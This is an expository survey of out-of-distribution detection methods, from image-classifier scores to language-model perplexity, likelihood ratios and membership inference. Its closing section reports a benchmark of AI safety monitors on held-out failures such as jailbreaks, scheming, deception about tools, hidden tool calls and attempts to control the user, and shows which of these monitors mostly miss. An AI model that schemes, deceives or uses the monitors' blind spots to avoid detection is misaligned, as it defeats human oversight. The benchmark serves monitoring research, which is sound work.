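A poor reference sample affects confidence and energy scores least, because it can misplace their threshold but can't change how they rank inputs. Distance scores are measured against the sample, so its faults change the ranking too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the training data can affect their method, but found that it still worked well with few training images or with some random labels. In those tests, however, the network and the detector learnt from the same data, whereas a user of a supplier's model fits the detector to a different sample from the one the network learnt from.

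For a Gaussian with 512 features and the correct mean and covariance, familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Suppose the reference scans come from a different scanner, which shifts each uncorrelated feature by half a standard deviation. The average squared distance of inputs from P then rises by 512 × 0.25 = 128, to 640. A threshold that flags 5% of the reference scans flags about 97% of inputs from P, and it accepts foreign inputs that lie near the mistaken mean.

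A small sample causes a different error, even when every input in it comes from P. If a user estimates the mean and covariance from 1,000 inputs, those inputs have an average squared distance of exactly 512, but new draws from P average about 1,055. This happens because the estimated covariance fits chance variation in the sample, and its inverse exaggerates departures from it. With 10,000 inputs, new draws average about 540, which is still almost a standard deviation too high. The user can detect this error with held-out inputs and correct the threshold, but the measure of distance remains distorted.

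Contamination makes foreign inputs look normal by stretching the covariance towards them. Suppose some foreign inputs lie 20 standard deviations from the familiar mean in a single direction. With a clean sample, that direction adds 400 to their squared distance, so they are easy to detect. If they make up 5% of the reference sample, they shift the mean towards themselves and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to 20. The direction then adds only 18, too little to stand out from the ordinary spread of 32 in squared distance. Foreign inputs that lie even further away are hardly easier to detect, because the contribution can never exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19.

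Gaps in the reference sample matter most when the classifier separates its classes well. A class with no reference examples has no mean, so the detector scores its inputs by their distance to another class's mean. Better separation increases that distance, which makes the detector more likely to flag the missing class as out-of-distribution even though the supplier trained on it.

Nearest-neighbour distance does not require estimating a covariance, but the choice of k trades errors from contamination against errors from gaps in the sample. With k = 1, a single foreign scan in the sample makes any similar scan look familiar. With k = 10, it takes ten such scans, but a rare disease with only six examples in the sample looks foreign, because the tenth neighbour of any new case is a scan of something else.

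## Working from the weights or the outputs alone

A user with no reference sample can still compute several scores, because a trained model holds some information about its training inputs. Training lowers the loss on draws from the training distribution P, so a familiar input usually gets a confident answer and would barely change the weights if training continued on it. Some layers also store averages over the training data. For language models, *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, without using any of the fine-tuning data, and finds that the main directions of the weight difference correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added.

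These scores rank inputs from more to less familiar. Turning a ranking into alarms with a known false-alarm rate takes something more.

### What the outputs contain

If a scan reader returns only "bleed" or "no bleed", the user can't compute an out-of-distribution score from its output on a single scan. If it also returns a probability, the user can compute softmax confidence. With two classes and no logits, few other scores are available, since the entropy of the prediction ranks scans in the same order.

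With more classes, the probabilities contain more information. One popular variant divides every logit by a large "temperature" T, such as 1,000, before applying the softmax function. The top probability is then approximately

1/K + (f_max − f̄)/(TK)

where K is the number of classes, f_max the largest logit and f̄ the average one. The variant therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average. Logits of 6, 5 and −5 give a confidence of 73% and a gap of 4, while logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 91% and a gap of only 2, so the two scores disagree about which input is more familiar. The user does not need the logits for this. Raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result, unless the supplier has rounded the small probabilities to zero.

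Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, compared the two scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The high temperature raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.919 to 0.931 but lowered it for random noise from 0.893 to 0.832.

### The size of a gradient

A user who has the weights can compute the loss gradient for an input, which measures how strongly training on that input would change the model. If training has made this gradient small on familiar inputs, a large one should indicate an unfamiliar input. The user has no correct label but can use the model's own answer instead. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found that the resulting gradient separates familiar and unfamiliar images poorly. They got much better results by using the uniform distribution over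 classes as the target. With this target, a large gradient indicates a familiar image, because the model's predictions on familiar images tend to be more confident and therefore further from uniform.

Their score, *GradNorm*, is the sum of the absolute values of that gradient over the last layer's weights. With a minus sign, so that higher means more foreign, it is

S(x) = −(1/K) · Σᵢ |zᵢ| · Σₖ |1 − K·p(k given x)|

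where z is the list of features. The first sum is the size of the features and the second is the distance of the prediction from uniform. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier is 99.3% confident about two inputs, and the absolute feature values total 40 for one and 15 for the other. Their scores are −39 and −15, so the second input ranks as less familiar although the confidence is the same. As the formula shows, GradNorm amounts to feature size times a measure of confidence, and nobody needs to compute a gradient to use it.

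On ImageNet, GradNorm had an average miss rate of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for both energy and feature size alone, and 73.2% for the output term alone. On a second network, GradNorm's miss rate was ten percentage points lower than energy's, but its average AUROC was only slightly higher (0.881 against 0.873). Tripling the width of one network lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789. The choice of layer also matters, since using gradients from all layers gave a miss rate of 69%. Huang and colleagues could compare these options because they had OOD images. A user without any has to assume that the same choice suits another model.

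*Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* derives a score from the same two quantities, feature size and output uncertainty. For the last layer, the sensitivity is ‖z‖² · (1 − Σₖ p(k given x)²). Familiar inputs tend to have larger features but less uncertainty, which push the product in opposite directions, so the paper favours scores that add the two quantities instead of multiplying them.

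### Averages stored in the layers

Begon and Geurts allow no samples, even for choosing settings. One of their indicators is based on the logit of the predicted class, which equals ‖w‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ plus a constant, where w is that class's weight vector, z is the feature vector, and θ is the angle between them. A well-trained network should make this logit high for familiar inputs, so the angle should be small. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the angle alone reached an AUROC of 0.934 for house numbers and 0.884 for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of other things.

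Batch-normalisation layers contain more direct information about P. During training, each layer records the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which it later uses to standardise new values. The indicator is the squared distance, in standard deviations, between an image's average in a channel and the stored mean, averaged over all channels. For example, if a channel's stored mean is 2.0 and its stored standard deviation is 0.5, an image that averages 3.5 in that channel is three standard deviations away and contributes 3² = 9 to the average.

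This indicator separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly and reached 0.803 for house numbers, but only 0.342 for Tiny ImageNet. That last score is well below chance, which means the Tiny ImageNet images tended to lie closer to the stored averages than CIFAR-10's own test images did. The stored values describe each channel separately, so the indicator misses an out-of-distribution image that is ordinary in every channel.

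Because no indicator works everywhere, Begon and Geurts add most of them together. The indicators have different scales, and the researchers have no familiar inputs to standardise them with, so they use each indicator's mean and standard deviation on images of random noise. The sum reached 0.978 for house numbers and 0.889 for Tiny ImageNet. A classifier trained on the indicators of both familiar and foreign images reached 0.998 and 0.908, so combining these indicators better could improve detection very little on Tiny ImageNet, the harder task. New classes in images very similar to the familiar ones remained hard to detect.

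### Smoothness between layers

Jelenić and colleagues, who sorted detectors by the access they require, designed their own method for users who have only the weights. *BLOOD* measures how strongly a small change in one layer's features h_l alters the next layer's:

φ_l(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j})²

A layer that triples small changes in one direction and halves them in another scores 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. Computing every derivative in a large network would take too long, so the method draws 50 pairs of random vectors v and w and averages (wᵀJv)², where J is the matrix of derivatives. The expected value of that average equals φ_l.

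The reasoning is that training makes the transformation between layers smooth around familiar inputs and leaves it rough elsewhere. Jelenić and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning two pre-trained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, to classify text. P here is the fine-tuning text, not the far larger pre-training collection. In most tasks, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar texts more than those of foreign texts. The exception was RoBERTa on the four most complex tasks. The researchers think that a hard task also makes the foreign regions rougher, which would help detection.

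They tested eight tasks on each of the two models, using sentences from a large general corpus as the out-of-distribution inputs. The version that scores only the last step between layers beat every other method that needs no data in 10 of the 16 cases. On the patent task with ELECTRA, it reached an AUROC of 0.967, against 0.846 for energy. Mahalanobis distance, which needs the training data, beat this version in 15 of the 16 cases, sometimes by a wide margin (0.935 against 0.747 on one RoBERTa task).

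The best layers vary by task. For news topics with RoBERTa, averaging over all layers gave 0.775 and the last step alone gave 0.620. For sentiment in film reviews, averaging gave 0.506 and the last step gave 0.728. A user with no data cannot tell which version to trust. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an entropy-based rule that selects informative layers without OOD data, and reports improvements of up to 10% over comparable methods.

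BLOOD also does worse when the classifier's task is easy. When the researchers cut the patent task to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while softmax confidence rose from 0.786 to 0.932. That is discouraging for a two-class scan reader. However, BLOOD beat every other method when models trained on film reviews received reviews of businesses. Its AUROCs were only 0.627 and 0.594, but softmax confidence scored 0.543 and 0.430. Softmax confidence probably did poorly because the business reviews are longer and easier to classify, which makes the models more confident about them.

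### Nudging an input

*how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, proposes a test that needs less computation. The user runs an input through the network, records a vector from a middle layer, then changes the input slightly and runs it again. The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The input counts as out-of-distribution if the score is high, meaning that the vector's direction hardly changed.

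The author attributes this to the network discarding information. A common type of unit (ReLU) outputs zero for every negative value, so −3 and −1 both become zero. The author expects a trained network to use its capacity to distinguish among familiar inputs and to "pinch" the remaining regions, so that different unfamiliar inputs get nearly the same vector.

One commenter doubted that four images, with a small difference between the first two, were much evidence. They also asked why a network should not change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others, which would break the score. The author answered with the pinching explanation, which doesn't rule this out. When others pointed to published detectors, the author objected that these need a dataset or merely restate that classifiers are less confident about foreign inputs. This is fair for much of the literature, though GradNorm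 needs neither labels nor a dataset to compute its score.

Very little was tested. The discussion mentions ordinary photographs, photographs with scribbles drawn on them, and, without figures, a replication on language models. It contains no error rates or comparison with softmax confidence.

Using BLOOD, Jelenić and colleagues also found that features of familiar inputs respond less to small changes, whereas the post predicts that they respond more. The two measures are not identical, because the angle a vector turns through depends on its length as well as on how far it moves. Moving sideways by 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees and one of length 2 by about 27. But familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors, at least in the last layers of classifiers, which should also make them turn less. The experiments used different kinds of network and different layers, so both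 results could hold in their own cases. Until someone tests the proposal on models with known training data, a user cannot be sure whether features of familiar inputs respond more or less.

### Gradients of a generative model

For a generative model p̂ with parameters θ, the gradient of the log-likelihood, g = ∇_θ log p̂(x), shows how training on x would change the model. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, base a score on its size:

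S(x) = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the model's own samples, so defining it requires no training data. Without F, the score would depend on how the programmer stores the parameters. If the programmer stored one at a tenth of its size and multiplied it by ten whenever the model used it, its gradient would be ten times as large, although the model would be unchanged. The score is the statistic from Rao's score test, which Bergamin and colleagues combined with typicality.

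Dauncey's blog post *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* describes the aim as finding structure that the model could learn but has not yet. A driver learns something from a first encounter with a skateboarder but nothing from an oddly shaped cloud, even though the cloud is improbable. The score also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density, because recoding the data multiplies the density by a factor that does not involve θ and so disappears from the gradient.

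The score can detect only differences that the model's parameters could represent. Suppose a model treats coin tosses as independent, with a 60% chance of heads. For 100 tosses with h heads, the score is (h − 60)²/24, which averages 1 over sequences sampled from the model. A run of 100 heads scores about 67. Sixty heads followed by forty tails scores zero, even though the order looks suspicious, because the model has no parameter for order.

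F is far too large to compute for a network with millions of parameters. Dauncey and colleagues approximate it using the size of the gradient in each layer. They estimate the typical sizes from a small held-out sample, so their practical method still needs some data.

### A ranking without a threshold

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. On one CIFAR-10 network, Begon and Geurts's summed indicator had a median of −138 for CIFAR-10 test images and −97 for Tiny ImageNet images. Random noise averages zero, but a threshold of zero would accept more than three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images as in-distribution. A threshold of −121 would flag roughly three quarters of them, along with nearly a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, but it can only be found by scoring in-distribution images.

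Begon and Geurts conclude that a user must label some inputs during use or assume something about the foreign ones. For example, a user who expects 1% of inputs to be foreign could flag the highest-scoring 1%. This method flags 1% of inputs however many are foreign, so in a month without foreign inputs every alarm is false.

A method called "training-free" can still require data. *Prototype Fusion* (2026), for example, uses a small labelled sample from P and sets its threshold on validation data.

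### The model as its own reference

The user of a generative model can get around this problem by drawing samples from the model and using them as the reference sample. The user can then set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, provided that the model's distribution p̂ equals P.

For some models, even sampling is unnecessary. A *probabilistic circuit* builds a distribution over many variables from simple distributions over single variables. Some nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, and others take weighted averages of distributions over the same group. Each node is itself a distribution over some of the variables. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this property to test a batch with only the trained circuit.

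Let L(x) be the list of probabilities that a chosen set of nodes assigns to x, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of L(x) under the circuit. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is the distance between the batch's average list and μ:

Δ = ‖ (1/M) Σₘ L(xₘ) − μ ‖

The test flags the batch if Δ exceeds

τ = √[ tr(Σ)/M + (z/M) · √(2 tr(Σ²)) ]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The formula follows from the behaviour of Δ² for batches from the circuit. Its mean is tr(Σ)/M and its variance is about 2tr(Σ²)/M², and the threshold treats it as normally distributed.

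The entry of μ for a node n that covers the variables in a group G is

μ_n = Σ p̂_G(x_G) · p_n(x_G)

summed over all possible values of those variables, where p̂_G is the whole circuit's distribution over the group. The number of terms is usually astronomical. But if all the circuit's products split the variables according to one common tree, the product of two such distributions is another circuit of manageable size, and one pass through it gives the exact sum. The covariances need products of three distributions. All of this happens once, before deployment.

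The loaded die can be modelled as a one-node circuit. L is 0.5 for a six and 0.1 for any other face, so μ is 0.30 and the variance is 0.04. For 100 throws, τ is about 0.036. A fair die has an average L of 0.167, which is 0.133 away from μ, so the test detects it easily. The earlier die that shows only sixes and ones, equally often, still passes at any batch size. More nodes would help, but some other distribution will always match on every chosen node, hence "pseudo-metric" in the paper's title.

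The formula treats Δ² as normal, but Δ² is skewed, so the false-alarm rate for the die is about 7% instead of 5%. In the experiments on tabular data, the rate on samples from the circuits was between 5.9% and 6.7%.

Those experiments used five public datasets, including census records and sensor readings. Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on half of the inputs from one class, kept the other half to measure false alarms on real data, and treated other classes as foreign. The table compares their test with typicality and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which both used samples from the circuit as their reference.

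| Test | Batch size M | False alarms, samples from the circuit | False alarms, real held-out data | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit test | 100 | 6.6% | 8.6% | 98.7% |
| MMD | 100 | 5.1% | 16.6% | 97.9% |
| Typicality | 100 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 60.8% |
| Circuit test | 1,000 | 6.1% | 17.8% | 100% |
| MMD | 1,000 | 4.7% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Typicality | 1,000 | 5.0% | 75.3% | 85.1% |

The circuit test does best overall, but its detection rates in the table are uncertain. Another comparison in the paper gives 91.8% for what appears to be the same test at M = 100, and 36.9% instead of 71.6% at M = 10. The competing tests drew only M reference samples from the circuit, although a user could draw any number. More samples would probably have raised both their detection rates and their false alarms on real data.

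The two false-alarm columns differ because the circuit does not match P exactly. The false-alarm rate stays near its target at every batch size on samples from the circuit, but rises with batch size on real data. This happens for the same reason that a small error in the reference entropy makes a typicality test unreliable on large batches.

On images of handwritten digits, the test's mistakes came mainly from error in the model. The circuit test wrongly flagged 17.8% of real batches of 1,000 at a resolution of 7 by 7 pixels, and 82.3% at the full 28 by 28. The circuit had learnt the larger images badly, so real digits did differ from what it represented. The test can also make the opposite mistake, because foreign inputs that resemble the model's faulty samples will tend to pass.

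A user without real data can measure only the false-alarm rate on the model's own samples, which looks fine whether the model fits the real data well or badly. Inspecting the samples can still expose a bad fit. At full resolution, the circuit's digits had visibly broken strokes, which is enough reason not to use its threshold on real digits.

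## Language models whose training text is undisclosed

A language model processes and predicts text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly every prompt longer than a sentence is absent from its training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, while even a very large training collection holds around 10¹³ tokens. A detector that flagged every new string would flag almost everything, usually for no good reason. For example, if someone invents a card game, states its rules and asks who won a hand, a current model will often answer correctly even though nobody has written about that game before.

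*AP-OOD* uses a common formal definition, in which a text is OOD if its probability under P is below some small number ε. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density does not apply here, because text is discrete and recoding it does not change its probabilities. However, a text's probability shrinks as it gets longer. If the average surprise is 3 nats per token, a text of 20 tokens has a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰ and one of 1,000 tokens about e⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Any fixed ε therefore makes all sufficiently long texts OOD, however ordinary they are.

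It is also unclear which distribution P should be, because suppliers pretrain a model on a vast collection of text and then fine-tune it in several stages on smaller collections. *AP-OOD* lists this ambiguity among the obstacles to OOD detection for large language models, along with undisclosed training data and the difficulty of identifying out-of-distribution text when the training text is so broad.

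### Three things an input can be far from

A user who asks whether a prompt is familiar might have any of three distributions in mind.

| Distribution | Who can sample it | What a departure from it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Usually only the supplier | The model lacks the language or the knowledge |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever did the fine-tuning | The model's trained behaviour may not carry over |
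| The deployer's expected traffic | The deployer, from logs or a trial run | People are using the system in ways the deployer did not plan for |

Suppose a firm uses a supplier's chat model to answer questions about tax forms. A request for a love poem is outside the firm's usual traffic, but both training collections probably contain many poems. If the firm has customers who speak a language with little written material, a tax question in that language is part of its usual traffic but probably rare in both collections.

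The first distribution is mostly unavailable. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data. Some research models are exceptions, such as Pythia, whose developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection. A firm that fine-tunes an open model has a complete sample of its own fine-tuning data, but not of the data the supplier used in earlier stages of training. The firm's traffic logs have the same limits as a hospital's past scans.

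### Perplexity

The most direct score is the model's surprise at the text. *Perplexity* averages the surprise over the T tokens and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p̂(xₜ given x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 4.5, the same as if each token were drawn at random from 4.5 equally likely ones. Perplexity averages over tokens, so long texts don't score high merely because they have more of them. For systems that summarise or translate, researchers often compute the perplexity of the output instead of the input.

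*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested perplexity as a score on a model trained to summarise BBC news. The model's perplexities on other news, forum posts and dialogues overlapped heavily with those on BBC articles, and CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than the BBC ones. The same failure is known from image models tested on photographs and house numbers. It matters in practice because, according to *AP-OOD*, a common error of such a summariser when given CNN articles is to output only a notice that all images are copyrighted. In that paper's tests, perplexity separated the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.417, which is worse than chance.

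Perplexity did better in translation, where its average AUROC of 0.72 matched that of Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* attributes the difference to how many good outputs each task allows. A sentence has few good translations, so high perplexity suggests that something is wrong. In summarization, perplexity can be high even when the article resembles the training data, because many different summaries would be good.

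### Distances between hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents each token by a vector, called its *hidden state*. Methods that use Mahalanobis distance usually average a text's hidden states into one vector and measure its distance from the averages of reference texts. Averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

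*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w and token vectors z₁, …, z_S, it computes

a(w) = Σₛ πₛ · wᵀzₛ, where πₛ = exp(β wᵀzₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β wᵀzᵣ)

so tokens that point along w count for more. The score compares a(w) with the same quantity computed over all the tokens of the reference texts together, squares the difference, and adds up the squares over many directions. In the example, with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, a familiar text has a(w) = 1.93 and a foreign text has a(w) = 0. If β is zero, all tokens count equally, and with as many directions as features the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

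With the BBC summariser, the average miss rate fell to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method and 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. In translation, the best average miss rate was still 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, so a user could hardly rely on either.

The method learnt its directions from 100,000 texts that the models had been trained on. This suits a firm that fine-tuned a model on its own data, but a firm using a supplier's model would have to substitute its own traffic for the training texts.

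### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, propose a score that needs no sample to compute. (Zhang is the co-author with Wischik of the earlier paper on likelihood ratios, and not the Zhang who studied failures of deep generative models.) If p₀ is the pretrained model and p₁ the same model after fine-tuning, the score is

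S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p₁(x)

This is a likelihood ratio like those used for images, with the fine-tuned model as P and the pretrained model as Q. This choice of Q assumes that foreign inputs are ordinary human language, which is much more specific than the assumption behind a uniform Q, under which nearly every foreign input would be a meaningless string of characters.

The subtraction also removes most of the effect of length. In an invented example, a familiar newsgroup post has 300 tokens, with an average surprise per token of 3.0 nats under the pretrained model and 2.6 under the fine-tuned one. A foreign sentence from a film review has 20 tokens, with averages of 3.5 and 3.8. The fine-tuned model's log-likelihood is −780 for the post and −76 for the sentence, so likelihood alone ranks the sentence as far more familiar. Subtracting gives scores of −120 for the post and 6 for the sentence,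 which correctly rank the sentence as less familiar.

The table gives AUROCs for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the familiar text in each row.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
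| Requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its 150 categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

On CLINC150, a method that also used the 150 category labels reached 0.982. The ratio does worse than likelihood only in the last row. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words to get past filters, which breaks the assumption that foreign text is ordinary language. When text is strange to both models, both likelihoods fall and the difference between them may hardly change, so the ratio is poor at detecting gibberish, though plain likelihood can detect it well.

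The ratio did worse on short questions. With MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, its AUROC was only 0.13 for yes-or-no questions about general facts. Because the fine-tuned model tends to respond to questions outside its field with absurd calculations, the researchers also had it answer the questions and scored its answers. Only the ratio for the answer alone beat chance in every test. The ratio for the answer given the question did better with MetaMath, reaching 0.988 for questions about everyday physical tasks, but fell to 0.005 on the same questions with a model fine-tuned on law.

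The method requires token probabilities from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model has these, but a customer of a commercial chat service generally does not have access to the pretrained version. The ratio also measures how familiar an input is relative to the fine-tuning data, so it provides little information about whether the pretraining text covered that input.

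### Why membership tests do not recover P

One might try to reconstruct the undisclosed training text through *membership inference*, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training set, one candidate at a time. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting overlap with training data and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. Some methods assume that a model gives training texts a higher probability than unseen texts, or than slightly altered copies of the same text. Others assume that the model can reproduce training texts word for word, or that its continuations of them vary less than its continuations of unseen texts.

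The researchers tested three of the assumptions, on absolute probability, recitation and variation, with models whose training data are public. From each domain, such as scientific papers or video subtitles, they took up to 1,000 texts from the training split and 1,000 from a held-out split. On pretraining data, all the tests performed close to chance, with average AUROCs ranging from 0.49 to 0.53 across domains. Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that pretraining covers so much text, so few times, that a model learns general patterns and retains little of most individual texts.

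Fine-tuning data was sometimes easier to detect. On one clinical dataset, perplexity over the first 200 tokens identified training texts with an AUROC of 0.994, but the tests averaged only 0.52 on another dataset used to fine-tune the same model.

The tests looked much better, or much worse, when the seen and unseen texts came from different domains. The AUROC was high when the seen texts came from a low-perplexity domain and the unseen texts from a high-perplexity one, and low when the domains were swapped, because the score reflected how predictable each domain is. Some successes reported elsewhere may have the same cause, since studies have often compared Wikipedia articles on older events with articles on events after the model's release, and these groups differ in more than whether the model was trained on them.

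Even a perfect membership test would not be an OOD detector, because a text can be a draw from P without being in the training set. A held-out scientific paper from the same source as the training papers is one example. A good OOD detector should be unable to separate it from the training papers, so an AUROC near 0.5 in the within-domain experiment is a bad result for a membership test but the right one for an OOD score. A perfect test would also identify only the training texts that someone thought to check. A user who tested a million web pages and found 200,000 members would have a genuine but biased sample of the training data. It would contain nothing from sources the user had overlooked, and it could not be used to estimate how common each kind of text is in P.

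### Scores that count tokens

Researchers with access to a model's internals have proposed many other scores. Saghir (2026), in *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*, finds that several of them mostly measure the length of the input. The tests used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compared ordinary text with toxic requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), hate speech and spam. These inputs differ from expected traffic but not necessarily from the training data, since pretraining text very probably includes spam and hate speech.

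Two of the scores, CED and RAUQ, use attention weights. When a model processes a token, each attention component spreads weights that add up to one over the tokens so far. At position t the entropy of those weights can be at most log t, so the highest possible average over a text of T tokens is

(1/T) Σₜ log t ≈ log T − 1

This ceiling is about 3.6 nats for 100 tokens and 4.7 for 300. The actual entropy need not rise with the ceiling, because the weights could stay concentrated on a few tokens, but in practice it did. Across the four tasks, the absolute correlation with length was 0.84 to 0.91 for average attention entropy, 0.87 to 0.97 for CED and 0.62 to 0.91 for RAUQ.

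Jailbreaks were about 3.2 times as long as the ordinary prompts, and spam about 2.5 times as long as ordinary messages. Counting tokens, without any model, therefore gave AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.919. To remove this advantage, Saghir sorted the texts into ten groups by length, drew equal numbers of ordinary and foreign texts from each group, and computed the AUROC on the result. The averages over the four tasks dropped to 0.491 for CED, 0.511 for RAUQ and 0.527 for attention entropy. The confidence score of WildGuard, a published safety classifier, fell from 0.80 to 0.54. (That result concerns how its confidence ranks inputs, and does not measure the accuracy of its yes-or-no verdicts.)

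Matching lengths is a strict test, because length can be a real difference between P and Q. If a deployer's customers write short messages and most attacks are long, a long message is somewhat suspicious. But a token count measures length with almost no computation, and a score that only tracks length will flag long harmless messages and miss short attacks.

Length may also explain part of the odd result for text messages. Zhang and colleagues used the same public collection of spam messages as the other study, where counting tokens alone scored 0.919. Because the total log-likelihood of a text falls with every token, much of the likelihood's 0.960 could have come from length. The ratio may have scored lower partly because it cancels length. Deliberate misspellings could still account for the rest.

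Saghir recommends scores based on hidden states, whose size does not depend on the length of the text. One such score uses nine numbers, such as the similarity between consecutive layers, to summarise how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and takes the Mahalanobis distance of those numbers from their usual values. The table compares this score with perplexity and last-layer nearest-neighbour distance, all on texts matched for length. In the news task, world news is in-distribution and science stories are out-of-distribution.

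| Foreign text | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours, last layer | Changes between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 0.409 | 0.664 | 0.590 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.240 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Hate speech | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.602 |
| Spam | 0.702 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| Science news | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Nearest neighbours did best when the foreign text was on a different topic, and changes between layers did best on jailbreaks, which can use much the same words as ordinary requests. Neither was much better than chance on hate speech. The 0.240 for perplexity means that jailbreaks were usually more predictable to the model than ordinary prompts of the same length. Reversing the score would improve detection of jailbreaks but worsen detection of spam, so a user would again have to know Q.

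A score can depend on length even when it is computed from a fixed number of entries. Nearest-neighbour distance on the model's input vectors, before any processing, uses a fixed number, yet its correlations with length ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. Its AUROC for jailbreaks fell from 0.759 to 0.389 after matching. It is safer to measure the correlation between score and length on the reference sample, which requires no foreign text.

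### Monitors with a deliberately restricted training set

Undisclosed training data make a detector hard to test as well as to build. A researcher who collects examples of a new failure cannot know whether the model's safety training already covered it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

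Feng and colleagues started from open pretrained models and trained safety classifiers on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They deliberately left seven types of failure out of the training data and used a language model to check samples for leaks. It flagged few samples, most of them wrongly. The failures are therefore new relative to the fine-tuning data, though not necessarily to the pretraining text. Feng and colleagues accept this because they think models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly after pretraining. The set-up also suits deployers, because anyone who trains a monitor knows what data it was trained on, even if the chat model it monitors is proprietary.

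The monitor's score is the classifier's score plus λ times an OOD score. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not lower detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which required no foreign examples. One OOD score is the conversation's perplexity under a model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. Another is the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's hidden state at the last token. The table gives detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

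| Type of failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
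| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar failures in the first row. For the seven new types alone, the detection rate rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raises the overall average by less than two percentage points.

No method caught 20% of the failures that involve tools or insecure code. Perplexity works on sycophancy because flattering words run through the whole reply, but when only one tool call in a conversation is wrong, a few surprising tokens barely change the average. Mahalanobis distance did somewhat better there because it used only the last token's hidden state. When the researchers averaged hidden states over all tokens instead, nearly all the improvement over the classifier disappeared.

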